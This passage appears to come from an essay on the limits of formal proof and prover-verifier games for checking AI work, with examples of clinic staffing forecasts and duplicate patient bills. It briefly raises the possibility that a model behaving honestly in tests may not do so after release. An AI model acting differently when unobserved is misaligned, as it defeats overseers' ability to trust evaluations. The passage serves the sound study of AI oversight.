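Mathematics suits formal proof because a theorem's terms can be defined exactly. Much of the work people give AI systems can't be defined that way. Nobody can write a formula for whether a summary is fair to a book, whether a bill is easy to understand or whether a health project deserves a second look. Carlsmith's hardest kind of research, such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, is mostly of this sort. So is the question of whether a model that behaves honestly in tests will still do so after its release.

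Prover-verifier games work without a formal statement, but they need known answers to train on, and experts in these areas often disagree about the answers. The games also depend on reasons that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues point out that people can easily recognise a face but struggle to explain how they know whose it is.

Lean can only partly check claims about the world. Suppose an agent advises the clinic that three nurses will be enough next winter. Lean can check a proof that three are enough if patients arrive at the same rate as last winter, but it can't show that they will. Because the formal version separates the calculation from the assumption, the manager can leave the calculation to Lean and concentrate on the assumption, which she may be better placed to judge than the agent. She might know, for instance, that a nearby clinic is about to close.

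Developers might prove what is easy to state instead of what matters. An agent could easily prove that the items on every bill add up to the total, but the patient who came at 11.40 p.m. would still have two bills, each with a correct total.
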